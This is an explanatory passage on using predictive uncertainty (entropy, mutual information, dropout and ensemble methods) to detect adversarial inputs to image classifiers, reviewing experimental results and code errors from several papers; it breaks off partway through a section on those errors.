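# Detecting adversarial inputs with uncertainty estimates, and how outliers in the training data affect detection

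## What are adversarial inputs, predictive uncertainty and training outliers?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class it has learnt. An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is a picture, text or other input that an attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Training classifiers to withstand such changes has proved hard, so some researchers have looked for ways to detect altered inputs and set them aside. One possible signal is the model's uncertainty. If it is higher for altered inputs than for ordinary ones, a system can withhold its prediction when uncertainty is high, or pass the input to a person.

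Whether uncertainty estimates can detect adversarial inputs depends on how one measures uncertainty and on the training data, particularly its outliers, which may be accidental or deliberate.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

A classifier learns by adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, write the attacker's problem as

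η* = argmax L(f(x + η), y), subject to ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is the original input, y its correct class, f the classifier, L the loss and η the change. The bound ε is the perturbation budget. The norm in the constraint is the maximum norm, the largest change to any single pixel. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and a budget of 8, the attacker may alter every pixel in the picture, but none by more than 8. Raising the loss is a means to an end: the attack succeeds once a change within the budget puts a wrong class on top. If no permitted change does so, that picture has no adversarial version at that budget.

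Researchers use the maximum norm because it is convenient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, allow any set of permitted changes that captures which pictures look alike to a person, and call for better notions of similarity than the one they use. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, say that "adversarial" has no precise definition. Many researchers call an input adversarial only if the model also gives the wrong class a high score. The weaker condition of misclassification within a stated budget is easier to check.

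Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why such a small change can be enough in a linear model, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, changing each pixel by ε, with the sign of the change matched to the sign of its weight, shifts the total by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays tiny. They argue that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

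Two gradient attacks recur throughout this literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) approximates the maximum loss in one step, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps the result within the budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM is faster but weaker, so a defence that stops only FGSM offers little protection. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Feng and colleagues warn that some defences make the gradients uninformative, so a gradient attack can fail even when adversarial inputs exist.

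In an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, made a network misclassify 89.4% of altered images of handwritten digits. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Adversarial training, which trains the model on correctly labelled perturbed inputs that are regenerated as it learns, cut the error rate to 17.9%, but average confidence in the remaining errors was still 81.4%. Mądry and colleagues later described adversarial training as choosing parameters to minimise the highest loss an attacker can cause. In 2017 they reached 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Seven years later, Feng and colleagues judged that only adversarial training had produced lasting robustness results at the usual perturbation budgets.

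All these attacks are fixed attacks, which are designed only to change the prediction and ignore any detector. An adaptive attack is designed to both change the prediction and evade the detector. A detector's success against fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that it would catch adaptive ones.

### From one network to a distribution over networks

The figure of 97.6% shows why the classifier's own probabilities are a poor way to detect adversarial inputs. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, explain that the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities, can return a probability of 1 for a point far from all the training data. The network is extrapolating at such a point, and other networks that fit the training data equally well might extrapolate differently. A single network's output doesn't reflect this possible disagreement.

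Smith and Gal distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a model that predicts coin flips should give heads and tails equal probability however many flips it has seen. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself, which arises when there is too little data to determine its parameters well. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty.

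To measure epistemic uncertainty one needs a distribution over models. In the Bayesian approach this is the posterior p(w | D), the probability of each setting w of the network's weights given the training data D. The prediction for an input x is then an average over all settings:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for neural networks. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) divides the approximations into those based on sampling and those based on optimisation.

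Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples by simulating a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior density. In the long run, the points it visits follow the true posterior. This takes an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) spread the work over 512 of Google's machine-learning chips, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They offered HMC as a reference for checking less demanding methods rather than for everyday use.

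Variational inference optimises. It fixes a simple family of distributions, often an independent bell curve for each weight, and searches it for the member q closest to the posterior. In practice that means maximising

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

The first term rewards weights that fit the data. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It penalises departures from the prior p(w), the distribution over weights assumed before training.

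Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step, a common way to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani showed that leaving dropout on at prediction time and running the same input through the network repeatedly produces varying outputs that behave like samples from an approximate posterior. A network that already uses dropout needs no retraining.

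Deep ensembles estimate predictive uncertainty without a Bayesian derivation. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks separately on the same data, each from its own random starting weights, and average their probabilities. They recommend five networks by default.

Deep ensembles may approximate the posterior better than the other methods that need less computation than HMC, even though they are the least Bayesian of them. Izmailov and colleagues found that the predictions of deep ensembles were closer to those of HMC than the predictions of standard variational inference were. This is probably because dropout and the usual variational families stay near a single solution, whereas separately trained networks reach different ones, an explanation that *Uncertainty quantification for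 trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) takes from earlier work. That survey still treats deep ensembles as the strongest method, at five times the computation of one network, although their lead narrows once each network's probabilities match its actual success rate. These comparisons don't cover attacks, and approximating the posterior closely doesn't guarantee good predictions on unfamiliar data, since Izmailov and colleagues' HMC networks generalised surprisingly badly when the test data shifted away from the training data.

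### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Suppose that one of these methods has supplied M networks, and that network m assigns the class probabilities p_m to some input. Write p̄ for their average. The entropy H[p] = −Σ p_c log p_c, summed over the classes c, is zero when all the probability sits on one class and largest when it is spread evenly. The predictive entropy H[p̄] splits exactly into two parts:

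H[p̄] = (1/M) Σ H[p_m] + I

The average of the individual entropies, called the expected entropy, measures aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the prediction and the model's parameters, and it measures epistemic uncertainty. Smith and Gal describe it as how much one would learn about the parameters from being told the correct label.

Take two classes and two ensemble members. One member predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and with natural logarithms, which give entropy in units called nats,

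0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368

Each member is fairly sure, they contradict each other, and more than half of the total is mutual information. Now let both members predict (0.5, 0.5). The average is the same, but

0.693 = 0.693 + 0

The members of an ensemble may all give similarly uncertain predictions for an ambiguous input, such as a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, or their predictions may disagree. A detector based on predictive entropy cannot distinguish these two cases, while one based on mutual information responds only to the disagreement.

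The split of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts has limits. If two members predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), they favour different classes, but the mutual information is only 0.020 nats because each member is so unsure. Gillis and Trappenberg report this as a known defect. They also call the split a modelling convention, since another choice of model or features can move the same variability from one part to the other. A more worrying case for detection is when both members predict (0.99, 0.01) and both are wrong. The predictive entropy is then 0.056 nats and the mutual information is zero, so neither measure can reveal an attack that leads all the members to the same confident mistake.

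A Dirichlet network needs only one pass, without sampling, to output the parameters α₁, …, α_K of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over all possible sets of probabilities for K classes. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced a version in which the network estimates an amount of evidence e_k for each class and sets α_k = e_k + 1. If S is the sum of the α_k, the expected probability of class k is α_k/S and the overall uncertainty is u = K/S. With ten classes and no evidence, S = 10 and u = 1. With 40 units of evidence for the first class and none for the others, S = 50, u = 0.2 and the expected probability of the first class is 41/50.

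The entropy split also works here, because the expected entropy of a Dirichlet distribution has an exact formula. For two classes, parameters (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give average probabilities of (0.5, 0.5). With (1, 1), which represents no evidence, the split is 0.693 = 0.500 + 0.193. With (50, 50), which represents plenty of evidence on both sides, it is 0.693 = 0.688 + 0.005. Sensoy and colleagues reported in 2018 that their networks were better than Bayesian ones at recognising unfamiliar inputs and withstanding attacks. But the 2026 survey notes that the amount of evidence is hard to calibrate and that the basic version tends to be overconfident far from the training data.

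### From a score to a detector

An uncertainty score becomes a detector when combined with a threshold τ. The system rejects every input that scores above τ and answers the rest. Feng and colleagues do this with predictive entropy.

The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold τ can raise either rate but never reduces it. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every τ and report the area under the curve, the AUROC. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three adversarial inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and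 three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the adversarial input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless when few false alarms are acceptable. If 5% of clean inputs, the blurred and unusual ones, score higher than every adversarial input, and all other clean inputs score lower, the AUROC is 0.95. But any threshold that flags fewer than 5% of clean inputs misses every adversarial input.

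A 5% false-positive rate is high when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of adversarial inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of clean ones, and one input in 1,000 is adversarial. Among 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 adversarial ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so about 1.9% of its 5,090 alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly one in a thousand. If half of all inputs were adversarial, 95% of the original detector's alarms would be real. Its detection rate, false-positive rate and AUROC are the same whether attacks are rare or common, so judging what share of its alarms are real also requires knowing how common attacks are.

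### Outliers in training, outliers at test time

Consider a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and a photograph of a lorry.

A contaminating outlier is an atypical or mislabelled training example that nobody has noticed. It could be a picture of a lorry or an ordinary cat labelled "dog", or a correctly labelled picture of a dog in fancy dress. Training treats such an example like any other and pushes the model towards confidence in whatever label it has.

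The developers may instead have added the lorry photograph on purpose, to train the model to give uncertain predictions on it. The photograph is then an auxiliary outlier. Outlier exposure, the best-known way to use such examples, pushes the model's predictions on them towards equal probabilities for all classes. Because the same photograph provides a nearly opposite training signal in the two cases, findings about one kind of training outlier cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

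The lorry may instead be absent from the training data and appear only when the classifier is in use. It is then an out-of-distribution input, which means it comes from a source or class that the training data do not represent. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that a network should be highly uncertain about such inputs because they are far from anything it has learnt.

An adversarial input is not by definition an outlier, although one influential hypothesis places adversarial inputs off the manifold of natural images. A slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the classifier has a correct answer to give. Standard adversarial training therefore keeps the label "dog" and trains the classifier to predict it, whereas outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain about auxiliary outliers.

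These categories are related in practice. Prior networks, a type of Dirichlet network, train on auxiliary outliers to correct their overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg observe that the correction depends on how well the chosen outliers represent the inputs the model later receives. Good representation is hard to achieve even when those inputs arrive by chance, and an attacker can look for inputs that the outliers don't represent.

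## Why would an adversarial perturbation raise or lower a model's uncertainty?

Natural images take up a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, since almost any random choice of pixels looks like static. The case for detection starts from the off-manifold hypothesis, which is that natural images lie on or near a thin, curved surface in this space, called the data manifold, and that an adversarial perturbation pushes an image off it. The training examples all come from this surface, so training determines how a model behaves there but leaves its behaviour elsewhere largely undetermined.

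If the hypothesis is right, a detector could use an input's distance from the manifold. Smith and Gal (2018) saw little promise in measuring this distance directly and proposed uncertainty as a proxy. Distance to the nearest training image is a poor guide because two pictures can differ in many pixels and still look alike to a person, and models of image density were hard to scale to so many dimensions. Networks that fit the training data equally well should agree about inputs on the manifold but extrapolate differently away from it, so mutual information should rise as an input moves off the manifold.

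A toy classifier with two input coordinates, x₁ and x₂, shows the mechanism. Suppose x₂ is zero in every training example, so that the manifold is a line. One model computes the score 4x₁ + 3x₂ and another computes 4x₁ − 3x₂. Each turns its score s into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) for the first class. No training example can tell these models apart. On the clean input (1, 0), which belongs to the first class, both give that class a probability of 0.982. An attacker who moves x₂ to −2 brings the first model's probability down to 0.119, but pushes the second model's up to almost 1. The predictive entropy is now

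0.686 = 0.183 + 0.503

and mutual information, which was zero before the attack, makes up most of it. A change of 2 to a single coordinate is large, but in a picture the same shift in score can come from tiny changes to thousands of pixels.

*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) rewrites mutual information as an expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, which makes its link to disagreement explicit. For M sampled models,

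I = (1/M) Σ KL(p_m ‖ p̄)

which is how far the individual predictions p_m lie, on average, from their mean p̄. It is zero only when all the models predict the same thing.

### Why not simply use entropy?

Predictive entropy also rises in the toy example. Smith and Gal object that it rises on ambiguous clean images too, such as the digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, so an entropy detector will raise false alarms. They suspect that earlier researchers who used predictive entropy missed the problem because their test sets contained too few such images.

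To demonstrate this, they blended pairs of handwritten digits from different classes in two ways. The first was to mix the pixel values, which gives a double exposure that resembles nothing in the training set. The second used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The possible codes make up the autoencoder's latent space. Mixing two codes and decoding the result gives an image that still looks handwritten, though it may be hard to read.

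Entropy was high along both kinds of blend wherever the class was unclear. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the latent blend but peaked in the middle of the pixel blend. In a comparison of halfway blends of 3,000 random digits, mutual information separated latent blends from pixel blends, but entropy did not.

This is good evidence that mutual information can distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity, at least on handwritten digits and provided that the autoencoder's output stays close to the manifold, as Smith and Gal assume. It is much weaker evidence about attacks, because a double exposure is a large, visible change, while an adversarial input may look identical to a clean one. It is still a hypothesis that adversarial inputs lie in the same sort of region as double exposures.

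### Variance as an approximation to mutual information

Some early detectors used other measures. In 2017, for example, Feinman and colleagues ran an input through a dropout network many times and measured the variance of the resulting probabilities. This worked fairly well in practice, although nobody had derived it from a principle. Smith and Gal's explanation is that the variance approximates the mutual information.

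Write p_mc for the probability that sampled model m gives to class c, and p̄_c for the average over the models. Mutual information is then

I = Σ_c [ (1/M) Σ_m p_mc log p_mc − p̄_c log p̄_c ]

Now replace each logarithm with the first term of its Taylor series around 1, log p ≈ p − 1. Each product p log p becomes p² − p. The linear terms cancel, because the average of the p_mc is p̄_c by definition, and this leaves

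I ≈ Σ_c [ (1/M) Σ_m p_mc² − p̄_c² ]

The bracket is the variance of the probability for class c. The score in the earlier work is the mean of these variances over the classes, so it differs from the sum only by a constant factor, which doesn't change how a detector ranks its inputs.

For the earlier pair of members at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the summed variance is 0.32 and the mutual information is 0.368. For the pair at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), both are 0.020. The approximation breaks down for confident predictions because they give some class a probability near zero, and p − 1 is close to log p only when p is close to 1. At p = 0.01, log p is −4.6 but p − 1 is −0.99. If two members predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.999, 0.001), their mutual information is about 0.0021 and their summed variance is 0.00004, about fifty times smaller.

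An error of that size can change the ranking. If two members predict (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), the mutual information and the summed variance are each about 0.0008. This input is much more suspicious than the previous one by variance, but less suspicious by mutual information. The expansion therefore gives a reasonable account of why variance worked when predictions were spread out, but a poor one for inputs on which the model's predictions are very confident, and many attacks produce such inputs.

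### A confident mistake limits mutual information

Smith and Gal also describe how an attack can make detection harder by lowering the model's uncertainty. An attacker usually lowers the probability of the correct class or raises that of a chosen wrong class. Because probabilities must sum to 1, this tends to concentrate them and lower the entropy, even if the attacker isn't trying to reduce uncertainty.

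This limits mutual information too, because the other part of predictive entropy, the expected entropy, is never negative:

I ≤ H[p̄]

If an attack brings the averaged prediction to (0.01, 0.99), the predictive entropy is 0.056 nats, and mutual information can be no higher. The maximum for any two-class prediction is 0.693 nats. With ten classes and the remaining 1% spread evenly over the other nine, the limit is only 0.078 nats.

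A small ensemble cannot reach the limit, because that would require one in a hundred members to be certain of the correct class and the rest to be certain of the wrong one. With ten members and the same average prediction, disagreement is greatest when nine are certain of the wrong class and the tenth gives the correct class a probability of 10%. The mutual information is then about 0.023.

The toy classifier shows both mechanisms if we change the second model's score to 4x₁ + x₂. The two models still agree on all the training data, but they now share a weakness because lowering x₂ lowers both scores.

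| x₂ | First model, probability of correct class | Second model, probability of correct class | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.090 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.693 | 0.328 |
| −10 | below 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

As the input moves away from the manifold, uncertainty rises and then falls. At x₂ = −10, the point in the table farthest from the training data, predictive entropy is only about a ninth of the clean input's. Distance from the data produces disagreement only if the models extrapolate in different directions. Here they extrapolate in the same direction at different rates, so they agree again once both have switched to the other class.

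Predictive entropy is only an upper bound on mutual information, so mutual information can rise even when entropy falls. Suppose all members of an ensemble give a slightly ambiguous photograph the probabilities (0.8, 0.2). The predictive entropy is 0.500 and the mutual information is zero. If an attack moves the average prediction to (0.01, 0.99) and the mutual information is then 0.02, entropy has fallen to 0.056 while mutual information has risen. A detector based on mutual information could still work, provided that clean inputs score below 0.02. On photographs of cats and dogs, Smith and Gal found that mutual information remained somewhat useful for detecting attacks on which entropy did worse than guessing.

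### Stopping at the boundary or going past it

Which of these effects is stronger depends largely on how far the attack pushes the input into the wrong class. If the input stops just across the decision boundary of the averaged prediction, the top two classes are almost tied, so neither can have a probability much above one half. Predictive entropy is then at least about 0.693 nats, however many classes there are. Mutual information can still be zero if all the members put the boundary in the same place, because they are then equally undecided there.

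Attacks that minimise the size of the change tend to produce these borderline inputs. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes such attacks, with an adjustable setting for how confident the model must be in the wrong answer. At the lowest setting, changing the input further once the class has changed does not improve the attack's objective.

PGD keeps raising the loss after the classifier has misclassified the input, so it tends to push the input far into the wrong class's region. FGSM takes only one step, in a direction computed at the original image. If the loss surface curves, that direction soon stops being the best one, and the step may end near a decision boundary or fail to reach the wrong class.

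The argument that attacks lower entropy has a gap when there are more than two classes. An attacker who only lowers the probability of the correct class could in principle leave the remaining probability spread over all the others. With ten classes and the correct one at zero, an even spread over the other nine has an entropy of 2.197 nats, close to the maximum of 2.303. The argument relies on probabilities summing to one, and it holds for two classes and for attacks that aim at a chosen wrong class. Whether other attacks lower entropy has to be tested empirically.

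### FGSM and PGD against an ensemble

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, ran such a comparison with many measures. They start by defining the uncertainty of a prediction as the cross-entropy between the model that makes the prediction and the true model that generated the data. This is the sum of the predicting model's entropy, which they treat as aleatoric uncertainty, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true model, which they treat as epistemic uncertainty.

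The true model is unknown, so an uncertainty measure has to approximate it with one other network, the average of all the sampled networks, or each sampled network in turn. The predicting model can likewise be one given network, the average, or each network in turn, which gives nine possible measures. Mutual information is the epistemic part of the measure that uses each network in turn as the predictor and the average to approximate the true model. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty under that measure, but it is the aleatoric part when the average makes the prediction. "Aleatoric" therefore covers more here than it does for Smith and Gal.

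Their image experiments used deep ensembles of ten networks. They attacked a single network rather than the ensemble's average, with perturbations of at most 8/255 in the maximum norm. They kept the test images that the network classified correctly and the attacked versions that fooled it. They computed each measure's AUROC for telling the two groups apart, over five runs.

FGSM raised the entropy of the attacked network, and it raised the entropy of the averaged prediction more clearly. The best detectors were the total and aleatoric measures based on the average or on each network in turn, including predictive entropy. The epistemic measures did worse. Schweighofer and colleagues call this surprising, and it is surprising under the off-manifold hypothesis, which predicts that networks disagree on adversarial inputs.

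Their results on out-of-distribution images are similar. They paired each of four training sets with several unfamiliar ones, and an epistemic measure performed best in only one of the sixteen pairings. They suggest that aleatoric measures may have done so well because these datasets have little noise. That explanation would make the results more consistent with Smith and Gal's reasoning than they first appear, because mutual information has an advantage over entropy when ambiguous clean inputs cause false alarms, and a clean, well-labelled dataset has few such inputs. Epistemic measures did outperform the others on CIFAR-10 photographs with moderate blur, noise and similar corruption, but the advantage disappeared at the highest severity.

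With PGD, the attacked network's entropy was lower on adversarial inputs than on clean ones, meaning it became more certain. The entropy of the averaged prediction still rose slightly. The epistemic measures were now the best detectors, and every measure had an AUROC above 0.5 except the attacked network's entropy and its cross-entropy with one other network.

An attack on one network in an ensemble can lower that network's entropy while raising the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction. Suppose ten networks each give the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.98, so that every entropy is 0.098. If an attack lowers one network's probability to 0.001 and leaves the others unchanged, that network's entropy falls to 0.008. The average probability falls to 0.882 and its entropy rises to 0.363, of which 0.274 is mutual information, reflecting the attacked network's disagreement with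 the other nine. Real attacks partly transfer from one network to another, so real results are less clear-cut, but the mechanism is the same.

The choice of target therefore matters. Schweighofer and colleagues expected an attack on the average to give fairly similar results, because adversarial inputs transfer well between networks of similar design. They didn't test this, and there is reason to doubt it. If an attack on the average pushes the input far enough past the decision boundary, it makes the average prediction confident, which lowers the maximum possible mutual information. An attack on one network doesn't have to do this. Epistemic measures may owe much of their success against PGD to the attack targeting only one of the ensemble's ten networks.

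The selection of images probably also makes all the measures look better than they are. Clean images that a network misclassifies tend to have high uncertainty, so leaving them out removes some of the most likely false alarms. Schweighofer and colleagues used the attacks to study the measures and do not claim robustness.

### When the threshold faces the wrong way

A detector that only flags inputs with uncertainty above a threshold τ fails when an attack lowers uncertainty, and lowering τ does not solve the problem. If every adversarial input has lower uncertainty than 80% of clean inputs, the detector must falsely flag at least 80% of clean inputs to catch any attack. The AUROC is then at most 0.2.

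In one sense an AUROC of 0.2 is as informative as one of 0.8, because it becomes 0.8 if the detector instead flags inputs with unusually *low* uncertainty. When Schweighofer and colleagues reversed the rule this way for their PGD inputs, the entropy of the attacked network went from useless to the best detector of all.

But the defender has to choose whether to flag high or low scores before knowing the attack. If half of all attacks raise the score, with an AUROC of 0.9, and the other half lower it, with an AUROC of 0.1, the AUROC for the whole mixture is the average, 0.5. Neither choice then does better than chance overall, even though each half is easy to separate from clean inputs on its own.

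A two-sided rule, which flags scores that are either too high or too low, can recover part of the loss. But it can also flag the easiest clean inputs, such as sharp, well-lit photographs, because they are among those with the lowest uncertainty. The rule is also fragile, since an attacker could keep the entropy close to its value on the original image. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that this would make their reversed detector useless.

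### The gaps in dropout uncertainty

So far we have assumed that the sampled models represent the whole range of models that fit the data. If they cover only part of that range, they can all agree on an input far from the manifold because the sample is missing the models that would have disagreed.

Smith and Gal found such gaps in Monte Carlo dropout. They trained an autoencoder to compress each handwritten digit to two numbers, so that they could plot the whole latent space in two dimensions. For each point in the plot, they decoded an image, ran it through a dropout network and recorded the uncertainty. Near the training digits, the results looked reasonable. Along the borders between classes, entropy was high and mutual information was low, as they should be for images that are ambiguous but similar to the training data.

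In some regions far from any training digit, the network was very confident even though the decoded images were nonsense. For example, it classified one meaningless squiggle as a 2. In other large regions, just as far from the data, entropy was high but mutual information was low, so the paper's preferred detector, which uses mutual information, would have missed images that the simpler entropy detector caught.

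They trace the holes to variational inference, of which dropout is an example. Its family of distributions may be too simple to represent the full posterior. Variational inference also minimises a Kullback–Leibler divergence that heavily penalises an approximation for putting probability where the posterior has little, but penalises it far less for leaving out regions where the posterior has plenty. Such approximations therefore stay near a single solution. Networks sampled from around that solution are similar and extrapolate in much the same way, like the two models in the table.

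If that diagnosis is correct, networks trained from different starting points should fill some of the holes. Smith and Gal trained a small ensemble of dropout networks, pooled their samples, and saw fewer regions of misplaced confidence on the map. They don't quantify the improvement. They warn that such an ensemble approximates the posterior well only if the posterior consists of many separate peaks of roughly equal weight and training reaches all of them about equally often.

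Schweighofer and colleagues' comparison of dropout with deep ensembles also supports this. On their four image sets, averaging a deep ensemble always gave better accuracy than using a single member. Averaging dropout samples gave about the same accuracy as running the network once with dropout switched off, as one would expect if the samples' predictions differed little in substance. The researchers suspect that which uncertainty measure works best depends strongly on whether the samples are drawn around one solution or several.

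The map is limited evidence about attacks because it covers only images that one decoder can generate from two numbers. The nonsense images in the holes are also nowhere near a real digit, whereas an attacker has to stay within a small distance of one. Smith and Gal suggest that similar holes may explain why dropout networks remain vulnerable to attack, though they found these networks harder to fool than the same networks without dropout. In 2018 they were therefore optimistic that a better approximation to the posterior would have fewer holes and, as a side effect, make networks more robust. That works only if the models in the fuller posterior disagree about adversarial inputs. If every good model has the same weakness, as in the table, sampling more of them doesn't remove the holes.

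## How well does uncertainty flag attacks that were not designed to evade it?

A fixed attack is the easiest test for a detector because the attacker does not try to evade it, but published results range from almost perfect detection to worse than guessing. The early studies mostly supported using uncertainty for detection, but a later examination of one study's code removed much of that support.

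### Dropout variance and feature density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built a detector from two scores. One is the variance of the predicted probabilities over 50 runs of a dropout network. The other is a density estimate, which measures how close an image lies to the training images of the class that the network has predicted. They measured closeness in the network's last hidden layer rather than in pixels, because they expected each class to form a simpler shape there. If φ(x) is the list of activations that image x produces in that layer, and X_t is the set of training images of the predicted class t, the density is

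K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²), summed over all x_i in X_t

A training image adds almost 1 to the sum if it is very close to x and almost nothing if it is far away. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly this contribution falls with distance.

The density and dropout scores can each catch images that the other misses. Suppose an attack makes a network read a handwritten 3 as an 8. If the altered image lands far from the real 8s, its density is low. If it lands close to them but also close to the decision boundary, its density may look normal, but the dropout runs give different predictions. Both scores can miss an image that lands close to the real 8s and far from the boundary.

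Feinman and colleagues tested the detector on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, on CIFAR-10, and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Their attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes repeated small steps much as PGD does, and two attacks that alter only some of the pixels. They ran BIM in two versions. One stopped as soon as the label changed, and the other continued well past that point. The negatives, meaning the inputs that the detector should leave alone, were clean images and copies with random noise of about the same size as the attack. A logistic regression combined the two scores, with these AUROCs:

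| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.906 | 0.722 | 0.890 |
| BIM, stopping at the boundary | 0.972 | 0.811 | 0.821 |
| BIM, continuing past it | 0.821 | 0.954 | 0.999 |
| Saliency-map attack (few pixels) | 0.981 | 0.915 | 0.913 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack (few pixels) | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.928 |
| All attacks together | 0.926 | 0.855 | 0.902 |

On CIFAR-10, the version of BIM that stopped at the boundary raised the variance of 83% of the images above that of the originals, but the version that continued past it did so for only 4%. A rule that flags high variance would therefore have failed badly on the longer attack. Density could make up for this failure, because the longer attack lowered the density of 99% of the images, compared with 76% for the shorter one. The variance results are also early evidence that an attack that goes far past the boundary lowers uncertainty.

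The MNIST figures come from large perturbations. The average FGSM perturbation had a Euclidean length of 6.22, a typical change of about 0.22 per pixel in a 784-pixel image with values from 0 to 1, which anyone could see. The CIFAR-10 perturbations were much smaller. For the version of BIM that stopped at the decision boundary, the typical change was about two levels out of 255. Carlini and Wagner later broke the detector with an adaptive attack, but their result doesn't show how well it detects attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

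### Mutual information on cats and dogs

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae also reported good detection in 2017, using four Bayesian methods and several measures of uncertainty. They tested only FGSM on MNIST, as Feng and colleagues point out, so their results cover only a weak attack on an easy dataset.

For a harder test, Smith and Gal took a ResNet, a standard deep image classifier, already trained on the large ImageNet photograph collection, and retrained its final layers to tell cats from dogs. They applied dropout only to the retrained layers and ran each image through the network 20 times. The sampled models therefore shared the earlier layers. If an attack distorted the features those layers produce, the distortion was the same for every model, which limited how far the models could disagree.

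They used FGSM, BIM and a version of BIM with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The budgets were 5 and 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The negatives were again clean and noisy images. For the dropout network, the results were:

| Attack | Budget | Share of labels changed | AUROC, predictive entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5 | 56% | 0.426 | 0.557 |
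| FGSM | 10 | 55% | 0.480 | 0.529 |
| BIM | 5 | 90% | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| BIM | 10 | 92% | 0.069 | 0.708 |
| BIM with momentum | 5 | 92% | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| BIM with momentum | 10 | 91% | 0.053 | 0.661 |

Mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.73 at best, far too low for a usable detector. Flagging inputs with unusually low entropy, rather than high entropy, would have achieved about 0.95 against BIM with momentum.

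One column of this table is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that dropout makes networks harder to fool. BIM with a budget of 5 changed 90% of the dropout network's labels but only 76% of the labels of the same network with dropout switched off. Part of the gap may come from mistakes that the dropout network already made on clean images, since Smith and Gal report that its accuracy was unusually low, but the figures are still not evidence that dropout added robustness.

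### Errors in the code

In 2024 Feng and colleagues went through the published code and found three errors that affect these results.

The first concerns batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales activations by their average and spread. During training, it computes these from the batch of images being processed together. After training, it should use stored values instead, but here it didn't, so an image's uncertainty depended partly on the other images in its batch. Those were all of the same kind, because the code processed the clean, noisy and adversarial images separately.

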